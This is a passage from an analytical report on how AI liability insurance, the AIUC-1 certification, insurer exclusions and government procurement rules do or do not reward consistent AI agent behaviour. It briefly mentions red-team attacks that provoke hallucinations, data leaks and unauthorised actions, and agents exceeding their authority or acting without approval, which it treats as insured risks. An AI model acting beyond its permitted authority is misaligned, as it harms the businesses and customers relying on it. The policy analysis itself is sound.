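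Those later measurements repeat the test over time, which is different from asking the same question repeatedly. Two versions of the chatbot can be equally accurate but fail on different questions, so a score of 95% in both January and June wouldn't rule out a change that matters to the airline. If the airline replaced the chatbot with one built on another model, the insurer would need a new baseline.

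### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC launched a certification standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC tests agents against the standard and offers liability cover to vendors and their customers. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, is one of Trout's co-authors. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), he describes the certificate and the insurance as two ways to create confidence between companies that sell agents and companies that buy them.

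Limebear explains the certification process in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Only four requirements concern reliability: safeguards against hallucinations, restrictions on unsafe use of tools, and outside testing of each. An agent can therefore earn the certificate largely through its resistance to attack and the quality of its controls, rather than the consistency of its ordinary answers.

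A company seeking the certificate first looks for gaps in its safeguards and fixes them. AIUC then attacks the live system to provoke hallucinations, data leaks and unauthorised actions. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the company has another full audit after a year.

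ElevenLabs used the certificate to get insurance for its voice agents, which answer calls for other businesses. The company says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". But its announcement doesn't give the pass rates, the severity of any failures or the number of times each test was run, so a reader can't tell how consistent the agents are. The total could mean that AIUC ran 1,167 different tests five times each, which would be useful evidence about variation between runs, or that it ran 5,835 different tests once each, which would instead be evidence about a wider range of attacks.

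Each risk category has about 417 tests on average. Even if an agent passed all 417 in one category, its true failure rate under similar attacks could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence, assuming the tests are independent. The failure rate in ordinary calls could be much lower, because most callers are not trying to break the agent. It could also be higher for types of request that the tests leave out.

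The certified company gets the full audit report, while its customers see the certificate and whatever else the company chooses to share. AIUC runs the tests, so as an underwriter it is better informed than most insurers. A rival insurer would have to ask ElevenLabs for the report.

The ElevenLabs results also don't show how every agent on its platform behaves. The company supplies the technology for more than three million agents, but each business adds its own instructions, data and tools. Limebear says businesses on the platform start with up to 75% of the certification requirements already met. It also says the Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time spent configuring tests. This makes certification much cheaper, but it also means many certified agents could share the same safeguards, and a flaw in one safeguard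 could affect them all.

### AIUC's overlapping roles

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises a more basic objection in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that those certificates make possible. He compares this to the credit-rating industry, in which the company that issues a bond also pays for its rating. Partly for that reason, many ratings were too generous in the years before the 2008 crisis. AIUC could likewise gain customers by making its tests easier to pass.

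Outside auditors are a partial safeguard. They collect evidence and write the reports, but AIUC decides which firms can act as auditors, and the company seeking the certificate chooses among them. Zeltser worries that auditors will compete for repeat business by promising a quick and easy process. The applicant can also largely decide what the audit covers, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". An airline could certify a version of its refund agent that only answers questions, then deploy one that also makes payments. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

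AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on agents they have certified would fall directly on AIUC. Kvist argues more broadly in Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk and that insurers can require customers to take particular precautions. The argument is reasonable in principle, because an insurer that passes a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, while a pure certification company may lose only some of its reputation.

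The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes an arrangement in which a partner insurer would be liable for claims, while AIUC would design the programme, price the risk and keep a commission. If AIUC earned a 20% commission on a $100,000 premium, it would receive $20,000 for approving the agent. If the agent later caused a $500,000 loss, the partner would pay.

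AIUC would still have some reason to test well. Mindgard says part of AIUC's commission may depend on how profitable the policies are, and a partner insurer that lost money could end the arrangement. But these incentives are weaker than having to pay the claims, and they take effect slowly if serious failures are rare. The partner insurer has the strongest reason to check AIUC's tests, so its access to the detailed results matters more than the certificate.

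### Rare failures and updates

Small samples remain a problem even when testing is frequent. Suppose the failure rate in one risk category rose from 0.5% to 1% in a new version of the ElevenLabs agent. In 417 tests, the expected number of failures would rise from about two to about four, a difference that often arises by chance. An insurer could combine results from several quarters, but by then the company might have changed the agent again.

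An update can also introduce errors that go undetected until the next test. If an airline with 10,000 requests a year updated its agent just after a quarterly test, the new version might handle about 2,500 requests before the next test. If the update broke the handling of bereavement fares, which make up a tenth of requests, the agent could make 250 errors in that time. Retesting after every significant update would be safer than retesting on a fixed schedule, but the insurer would need to know when updates happen, and providers do not always make that clear.

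### Outside auditors for the model providers

Insurers could learn more if outside auditors examined the model providers as well as the companies that use their models. Such audits could help most with failures that many policyholders share. An airline cannot tell its insurer how OpenAI tests an update before release, or how many other companies a faulty update would affect, but an auditor examining OpenAI might be able to. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply most of the models that businesses use, so auditing these three would cover much of the market.

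The audits would be less likely to show how a particular agent behaves, since that also depends on the deployer's instructions, tools and controls. They might not measure behaviour at all, because an audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company follows its procedures. Zeltser's concern about incentives in AIUC-1 would also apply if the providers chose and paid their own auditors.

Insurers would benefit only if they could see the findings. A statement that a provider had followed its procedures would add little to what underwriters already know. They could judge much better whether the next update is likely to cause unexpected behaviour if they had failure rates for successive versions of a model, measured on the same tests with each test run many times.

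## Do premiums, policy terms and exclusions reward steadier behaviour?

Better information about an agent affects a deployer's insurance only if the insurer uses it to set the price or terms. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but most insurers still charge the same for a steady agent as for an erratic one, and many have received permission to exclude both from coverage.

### A premium based on test scores

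Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for the premium:

(severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The other three are multipliers for the agent's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and accumulation risk.

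The performance evaluations described earlier would supply the probability in place of past claims, and red teaming would help to estimate severity.

Suppose an airline's refund agent handles 100,000 requests a year, gets 1% of its test cases wrong, and costs the airline $100 per error. The expected loss is $100,000. With multipliers of 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the industry and 1.1 for accumulation, and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $132,000. An agent with an error rate of 0.8% would cost $105,600 to insure.

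That discount rewards lower average harm, but the formula has no term for how much one customer's losses vary from year to year. An agent that makes 1,000 scattered errors every year has the same expected loss as one that makes 10,000 errors in one year out of ten, so the premium for each would be $132,000 if the multipliers were the same. The accumulation multiplier would raise the second agent's premium only if its defect also affected other policyholders.

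The system multiplier could reward predictable safeguards. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Some defences guarantee protection by keeping instructions separate from untrusted data. Others try to recognise attacks, and a creative attacker can get past them. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to charge less for systems that use the guaranteed defences. An airline could earn that discount without changing its model.

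### How insurers price AI now

Actual pricing is much cruder. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, describes a small group of specialists who test AI systems and a much larger group of insurers that don't measure AI risk at all. Technology companies can add an AI clause to ordinary errors and omissions insurance, which covers clients' losses from professional mistakes. The insurer bases the premium on the company's revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

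Under this approach, two companies of the same size in the same industry pay the same premium until one of them makes a claim.

General liability insurers, which cover injuries and property damage, seem to know even less. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that these insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

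Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers should offer meaningful discounts for good controls. They point out that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports, and that cyber insurers routinely offer up to 25% off for excellent security. The launch reports for two of the newest AI insurance products, from Cowbell and Testudo, mention no comparable discount for good test results, particular guardrails or a fixed model version.

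Underwriters may be quoting lower prices after good tests without announcing it. Many AI policies come from *non-admitted* insurers, which generally don't need a state's approval for their rates. Munich Re's performance cover, described earlier, comes closest to a price tied to a model version, since the insurer may raise its fee if the underlying model gets worse.

Proeve says test results have had little effect on prices because underwriters need a measurement that predicts how often losses will occur and how much they will cost, and he has not seen anyone demonstrate one publicly. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that current evaluations were not fit for underwriting. Proeve, who used to work for a cyber insurer, says insurers also have a legal reason not to look too closely, because an insurer that finds a fault in a customer's system and does nothing about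 it may face claims itself.

At least one large insurer recognises that some kinds of inconsistency are expensive. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* links variation in AI behaviour under "slightly different conditions" to uncertain evidence and higher legal costs. If a passenger says that an airline's AI agent promised a refund and the airline can't reproduce the promise, the two sides may need expert witnesses to settle a small dispute. An insurer would then have reason to charge more to cover an inconsistent agent, even if that agent made no more errors than a consistent one. However, an insurer can recognise this cost without yet including it in premiums.

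### Pricing an agent one task at a time

Xu and colleagues tested a much finer method than either revenue or a benchmark score. It uses an agent's *trace*, the record of every action it took during a task. Each action gets a score:

α × (w₁β + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

Here α is how hard the action is to undo; β is how much it could affect, rescaled to between 0 and 1; γ is how uncertain the agent is; δ reflects the action's timing; and ε is how clearly someone could show that the agent caused the harm. The weights, w₁ to w₄, depend on the kind of work. The value of α runs from 0 for reading a file to 1 for permanently deleting one, so an action that makes no changes adds 0 to the score. The method combines the scores into a probability of failure, then uses the customer's assets and policy terms to estimate the loss.

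Inconsistency enters only through γ. The researchers suggest measuring it by having the agent choose its next action several times and checking whether the choices agree.

In the change to a live customer database described earlier, which has an expected loss of $6,453, γ matters much less than α. The risky step has an α of 0.9 and a γ of 0.4. If the agent had been completely certain about that step, the same formulas would put the expected loss at about $5,300, or 18% lower. If the change had been as easy to undo as a database entry with a rollback option, which the researchers rate at 0.2, the expected loss would be about $2,000, or 68% lower. A customer could therefore save far more with a good backup system than with a perfectly consistent model. The weights are the researchers' judgement, but insurers would probably also care more about whether a mistake is permanent than about how consistent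 the model is.

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for four types of customer, whose average assets ranged from $2,000 to $250,000. When the insurer charged everyone using the same model one price, that price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 a task. Basing the price on the trace and the customer's circumstances cut the average error to $569.

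The single price also made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then stopped buying insurance, so the remaining customers were riskier on average and the single price rose.

The size of the improvement is weak evidence of what a real insurer would achieve. The simulation generated each trace from the task's true chance of failure plus a little noise, so the trace was bound to be informative. The customers' assets also differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and an insurer could learn about those differences without a trace.

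The second experiment compared better pricing with better controls, using the 1,000 software-engineering runs described earlier, which came from a collection called SWE-smith:

| Policy | Tasks with an intervention | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate premiums only | none | about $11,000 |
| Intervene in every deletion, database change or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
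| Intervene when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

Accurate premiums left the worst losses unchanged because a premium only moves the loss from one company to another. The 72% reduction mentioned earlier came entirely from intervening before the agent acted. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but reviewed 51.3% of tasks.

A real premium might reduce losses by leading customers to add such controls. The experiment held customers' behaviour fixed, so it could not measure this.

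Xu and colleagues based the scale of the losses on 31 public cases, not on insurers' claims. Experts reviewed 300 of the traces and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. This agreement supports the method's logic but not the size of the losses. The paper presents its results as a way to rank policies, not as final insurance rates.

Neither experiment tests whether an insurer would charge less for a consistent agent. SWE-smith records each task only once, so the researchers could not measure γ and left it out of the scores for those traces.

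### Why a narrow role is easier to price

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price cover for an agent in a defined role but not for a general-purpose agent. A defined role fixes the kind of task, limits what the agent may do, and produces records of similar work. An airline's agent would have a defined role if it only handled refund requests of up to $500, but not if it did whatever the staff asked.

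Their argument is partly statistical. Suppose an insurer has n records and needs d numbers to describe each trace. Leaving out a term for the level of confidence, the reduction in squared pricing error from using traces is at least

Δ − K × √(d × log(n) / n)

Δ measures how much expected losses differ among customers and traces that share a model. K is a constant that depends on the size of the possible losses and the scale of the measurements. The second part is the penalty for having too little data. It grows with d, so the insurer needs a number of records roughly proportional to d to keep it small.

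A refund agent that takes at most 20 steps, with ten measurements at each step, has a d of 200. A general agent that takes up to 500 steps, with 100 measurements at each, has a d of 50,000. The insurer would need about 250 times as many records for the general agent, and the provider would probably have changed the model several times before the insurer could collect them.

The formula guarantees an improvement when there is enough data, but pricing might still work with less. An insurer might also find a way to summarise a general agent's behaviour in a few numbers. Xu and colleagues accept this, but reply that customers and claims adjusters also need to know which activities the policy covers, and they could not learn this from a statistical summary.

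This gives insurance a plausible way to reward predictability. An airline that wants cover may have to give its agent a narrow, repetitive job. But this limits the agent's job more than the choice of model, since the airline could still use the most capable model available.

### From silent coverage to exclusions

Many AI losses still fall under silent coverage, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, by the law firm Jones Day, gives the example of employment practices insurance, which may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool.

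Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about the insurability of AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that silent coverage already exists, and they expect affirmative coverage to grow the way cyber insurance grew into a $16.6 billion US market. They may be right about how much cover companies will be able to buy, but silent coverage does not reward predictable models.

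Insurers are now moving to end it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) exclusion mentioned earlier, CG 40 47, is the broadest of three optional forms introduced in January 2026:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability policies if the harm arises out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
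- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for harm from products and completed work.

ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a connection to AI triggers the exclusion, however small a part AI played in the work. A builder who used AI for one estimate might lose cover for a later claim about the whole project.

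These exclusions would make little difference to the airline's refund agent, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss, such as an overpriced ticket. The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a more relevant exclusion in 2025. Berkley calls it "absolute" and designed it for policies that cover errors and omissions, directors and officers, and people who manage benefit plans.

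National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, including claims over promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent. A claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada would be excluded, as would a claim that a company had poor AI training or no AI policy.

Berkley's definition of AI is wider than ISO's. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This could include a conventional fraud detector that always gives the same transaction the same score. CSIS adds that the exclusion covers alleged use, so the insurer could invoke it even if the plaintiff had only weak evidence that AI was involved.

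Courts might not read these clauses so broadly. Jones Day notes that courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of the policyholder. Lyons expects new disputes over the exclusions' scope.

### How far the exclusions have spread

By 31 July 2026, insurers had filed generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records, of which 2,369 were in force. Filings peaked at 413 in February. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. It cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests.

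W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed generative AI exclusions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The evidence does not establish the headline's claim, because a filing in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state, not that it has added it to any particular policy. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

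In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, did not know how many insurers were adopting the AI exclusion forms he had helped write. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says this may not be clear until customers renew their policies. She thinks some insurers will hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, and that others will cover AI for an extra premium.

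*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's bleaker view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. The filings support her on the direction of change, but they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

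### What a blanket exclusion does to incentives

A blanket exclusion gives the insurer no reason to measure a model's behaviour, because the insurer pays nothing however consistent the agent's answers are. The airline can't regain its cover by switching models.

However, the exclusions are optional, so an underwriter could use them selectively. A company with a reckless agent might get CG 40 47, a safer company might get the narrower CG 40 48, and a third might get neither. Jones Day advises businesses to negotiate exceptions for incidental uses of AI. Selective use of the exclusions could come to reward predictable behaviour, but there is no public evidence that underwriters choose on that basis.

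Exclusions favour predictability in one crude way, because they can give companies a reason to use ordinary software instead of an AI agent. ISO's definition covers systems that are trained on data and create content, so an online refund form that follows fixed rules should fall outside it. A company that chose such a form to keep its cover would get a more predictable system but give up a great deal of capability. This moves buyers away from generative AI but doesn't favour one generative model over another.

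An exclusion may give a deployer that can pay its debts a stronger incentive to find a safer agent. Under silent coverage, the insurer pays for most of the agent's mistakes and the premium barely responds to them. Once the exclusion applies, the airline pays for all of them itself. Replacing an agent that causes $100,000 of losses a year with one that causes half as much then saves the airline $50,000 a year, even though the insurer offers no discount. If the airline dislikes large losses, it will also pay something for an agent whose losses vary less.

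A company with few assets may do the opposite. The uninsured start-up described earlier was better off with booking agent B than with agent A, because it had to pay for A's smaller losses every year but could not pay for B's rare disasters.

If a silent policy covers all these losses, the start-up has little reason to prefer either agent, and its customers get compensation. An exclusion again gives the start-up a reason to choose agent B, whose losses are less predictable, and leaves its customers to bear most of the harm.

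Some start-ups could not take that gamble. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers without proof of the right insurance. If an airline requires its contractors to have AI cover, a start-up whose policy excludes AI loses the contract whichever agent it uses. The requirement protects the airline, but again it does not reward the start-up for choosing a steadier model.

### Deductibles and limits

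Even a policy that covers AI can reward the wrong kind of steadiness if its price doesn't depend on the model. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay.

Suppose an airline's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, both applied to the year's total losses. Agent A causes close to $50,000 of losses every year, of which the airline pays about $48,000 on average and the insurer pays about $2,000. Agent B causes no losses in nine years out of ten and $500,000 in the tenth, when the airline pays the $50,000 deductible and the $200,000 above the insurer's limit. The airline therefore pays an average of $25,000 a year with agent B.

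If the premium is the same for both agents, the airline saves $23,000 a year by choosing agent B, whose losses are less predictable. A lower limit would reduce this saving. With a limit of $20,000, the airline would pay $480,000 in a bad year, and the two agents would cost it the same on average. Low limits, which are common in AI insurance, therefore give the airline more reason to worry about rare disasters.

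Trout and colleagues think the most workable way to control accumulation risk at present is for insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, such as hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. If insurers did this, their prices would mostly reflect the deployer's safeguards. They would have little reason to offer a discount for a more consistent model, because they would not cover the losses that inconsistency causes.

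### Policies sold into the gap

Rosanes reports that no admitted product replaces the cover that the ISO exclusions remove. An admitted insurer has a licence from the state, and if it fails, a state fund usually pays at least part of its customers' claims. Most of the new AI policies lack that protection.

Cowbell, a cyber insurer for small and medium-sized companies, announced a separate AI liability policy in November 2026 for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. It will sell the policy through wholesale brokers as non-admitted cover from 1 January 2027 (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*).

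An "AI Incident" triggers cover under Cowbell's AI liability policy. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count, such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The list also includes unstable behaviour and model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. Cowbell will pay to investigate the incident and correct the output, and may cover funds that the business cannot recover. It will also pay unauthorised usage charges, for example when an agent gets stuck in a loop. If customers sue, the policy may cover legal costs and damages.

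Cowbell's policy therefore covers behavioural variance by name. If every customer pays the same rate, the policy weakens the incentive to buy a steady agent, because Cowbell pays when an unstable one goes wrong. Cowbell would preserve the incentive only by charging more for unstable agents or refusing to insure them. It may do so, since Proeve reports that the company added AI factors to its cyber risk ratings in July, but the Insurance Journal article doesn't give the new policy's premium, limit or pricing method.

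Cowbell's earlier product, Prime One, is a cyber policy with affirmative AI cover. According to Cowbell (2026), it has a maximum limit of $10 million and is aimed at organisations with annual revenues of $250 million to $1 billion.

Testudo, which sells through Lloyd's, covers claims from other people for mistakes in AI output, including financial losses, defamation, copyright infringement, injuries and leaks of private information. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written before the launch, says the policy is for companies that use other companies' AI systems, such as customer service chatbots. Testudo would not yet insure AI developers, or vendors that customise a general model for a particular product. The only published figure for the policy's limit appears to be $9.25 million per risk. It comes from AgentInsured's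 *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), an unsigned web page, so it may be wrong.

Testudo promised not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits", and Proeve says it bases its underwriting on data about AI lawsuits. That data could show which industries and uses lead to the most claims. It would be much less useful for comparing two airlines' refund agents, since neither agent may ever have led to a lawsuit. An airline could therefore buy Testudo's policy fairly easily, but would have no obvious way to earn a lower premium by choosing a more consistent agent.

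Other insurers attach conditions to cover. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, require companies to answer structured questions about how they govern their AI. Proeve says most AI underwriting now depends on this kind of evidence, such as whether people approve new deployments and supervise AI agents. He doubts that it is enough, because cyber insurers used to ask whether customers required a second proof of identity at login, and many who answered yes had not set it up properly.

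Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that had raised $10 million by October 2026, plans to go further. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. The plan is close to what Xu and colleagues tested, and it would give Harbor a financial reason to make the blocking work. Harbor could also learn which models it blocks most often and charge more to cover them. But if its controls work well, the choice of model will matter less, because Harbor will stop most of an erratic agent's mistakes before they lead to claims.

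The limits on all these policies are small compared with the largest risks. Trout and colleagues put the maximum cover under separate AI policies at $50 million, and describe the policies as expensive and often narrow. A large company with more than that to lose will still bear most of the cost of a disaster.

### Restricted modes

*AI Liability Insurance Arrives*, an article in Communications of the ACM, suggests that models might run in restricted modes, giving up capability in return for lower premiums.

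A restricted mode for the refund agent might cap refunds at $200 and send larger ones to staff. Suppose the annual premium is $132,000 without restrictions and $80,000 with them. If handling the larger refunds takes $30,000 of extra staff time a year, the airline saves $22,000 by accepting the restrictions. If it takes $60,000, the airline loses $8,000 and should keep the unrestricted agent.

The insurer would have to be sure that the restrictions stayed in place. A promise on an application form would be weak evidence, since an employee could lift a refund cap during a busy week. A restricted mode that the provider enforced and logged would be much more reliable. The insurer would also have to know how much the restrictions reduce losses. This is fairly easy for a refund cap, because it limits the loss from any single error, however the model behaves.

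Restrictions could even make a capable but erratic model more attractive, because the airline gains less from paying for a steadier model once the agent can't make its most expensive mistakes.

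## Do procurement rules ask for predictable behaviour?

Buyers can make consistent behaviour a condition of purchase without waiting for insurers to reward it. Some public buyers now test models themselves and ask for time to try out replacements, but none of the main US or EU procurement rules appears to set a minimum score for consistency.

### US federal purchases

Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. He signed two memos on buying AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) sets general rules, and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) adds requirements for large language models.

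The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies buy through, added its own contract clause in 2026. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it use the clause before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| | M-25-22 | M-26-04 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts covered from | 30 September 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 19 October 2026 |
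| Repeated runs of each test | No requirement | No requirement | None reported |
| Minimum consistency | None | None | None reported |
| Notice of model changes | Agencies should consider asking for it | Agencies should consider asking for updated documents | Compulsory for harmful changes |
| Access to the old version | Rollback encouraged | No provision | Overlap with the new version |
| Logs | No specific rule | No provision | Summary of recorded actions |
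| AI insurance | None | None | None reported |

M-25-22 says that the AI systems agencies buy must "deliver consistent results", but it does not define consistency or explain how to measure it. Its testing rules are more useful. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, such as quarterly or twice a year. If the agency runs its own tests, it must use data that resemble real use as closely as possible and that the vendor cannot see, so the vendor can't tune its model to the test.

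Suppose an agency keeps 500 past benefit applications and runs a model through them every quarter. If the model has an independent 90% chance of deciding each application correctly on each run, its total will stay at about 450 correct. But about 90 of the 500 results will change between right and wrong from one quarter to the next. The agency would notice only if it compared the results case by case, and it would need several runs in the same quarter to know whether an update caused the changes. M-25-22 lets the agency decide whether to do either.

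The memo is weaker on new versions. It encourages but does not oblige agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. The memo also exempts national security systems and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

M-26-04 mostly collects documents. It carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models to be truthful and politically neutral. At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for four things:

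- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card or similar summary, which often includes benchmark scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

Agencies may also ask for test results, but they don't have to. One kind of test uses pairs of political prompts, such as a request for the best case for a tax cut and a matching request about a tax rise. The vendor runs the test, which checks whether a model treats similar requests alike, but only on political topics. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

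The memo has some force because it tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's losses. The procurement rule therefore creates liability for misleading the government about compliance, not for selling an erratic model. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued mandatory instructions for its own purchases in response to the memo, which expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

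### The GSA clause

GSA's clause goes further on changes between versions. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on technology management, describes the clause's main terms. Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may also run automated benchmarks on the system as provided to its users, not only on the underlying model.

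Thirty days is long enough for a useful test of consistency. An agency could run 400 past requests ten times each on both versions, 8,000 runs in total, and automate most of the work. But an agency that handles 10,000 requests a year would receive only about 820 new ones in that time, so it would probably miss a rare failure that its old requests did not trigger.

The overlap also depends on who controls the model. If another company decides to retire it, the contractor only has to report this within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. This exception could be large, since Vought notes that agencies commonly get language models through resellers and other intermediaries.

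The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens safeguards, makes the output less truthful or otherwise degrades performance. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If identifying it takes 20 days, the agency may use the worse version for 27 days before being told. The clause also requires a summary of recorded actions, such as which model handled a request and which sources the system retrieved, but only if the system already performs and records those functions.

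Will reports that the government can suspend use of a model "at any time". A June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor fixed performance problems. The final wording gives the government more power but ties suspension less closely to performance, because an agency could suspend a steady model for some other reason.

The clause is in effect, but it is too new for many contracts to have tested it. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of commercial contracts. Formal rulemaking will follow and could change the terms.

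### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 comes closer to a legal duty to be predictable. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. In the instructions for use, the supplier must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured.

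The article sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or consistency and no required number of test runs. "Consistently" could mean that average accuracy stays at 90% from year to year, a standard an agent could meet while making errors on different customers every day. Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically and suppliers to reassess a system after a substantial modification, but none requires AI insurance.

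High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so the airline's refund agent would probably fall outside the article. For most of these uses, the supplier checks its own compliance. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the Act requires processes but not measurement of a deployed agent's reliability. That seems right, although future technical standards could make the duty more exact.

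Article 15 has had little time to influence purchases. The Act originally scheduled it to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### Banks and minimum scores

US regulators have expected banks to validate and monitor their models since 2011. Their current guidance, SR 26-2, dates from April 2026 and excludes generative AI and AI agents, for which it refers banks to their broader risk-management practices. Banks therefore have detailed guidance on checking conventional statistical models but not agents. Hsu, a former head of the agency that supervises national banks, and his colleagues say the exclusion gives banks more flexibility but leaves a gap in what supervisors expect.

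The proposed Agent Reliability Profile is a document that states what one deployed agent may do, how independently, in what setting and under which controls. It is a voluntary working draft that no regulator requires. In one example, a bank's agent that investigates problem payments may read records and draft notes but may not move money, and a person must approve every material action. If the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent.

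Hsu and colleagues ask for repeated runs and would report most of the metrics that Rabanser and colleagues proposed, without combining them into one score. The bank sets minimum scores, or "floors", before it runs the tests. An agent that misses a safety floor gets no Profile, however good its average performance.

The rules leave open how many times to repeat a test, which matters a great deal when the minimum standard allows no failures. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action an average of once every 500 runs. It has about an 82% chance of passing a test of 100 runs, but only about a 14% chance of passing a test of 1,000. A vendor that tests its agent thoroughly is therefore more likely to fail than one that barely tests it, unless the buyer sets the same number of runs for everyone.

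A Profile can also be compiled without testing the agent. At Level 1, the bank uses only its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does. A buyer who asks a vendor for a Profile without naming a level may receive one that involved no testing.

The proposal does test human approval, a control that people writing the paperwork usually assume works. If the logs show that staff approve almost everything without thinking, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Testers can also insert harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch.

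### How a floor can exclude the more capable model

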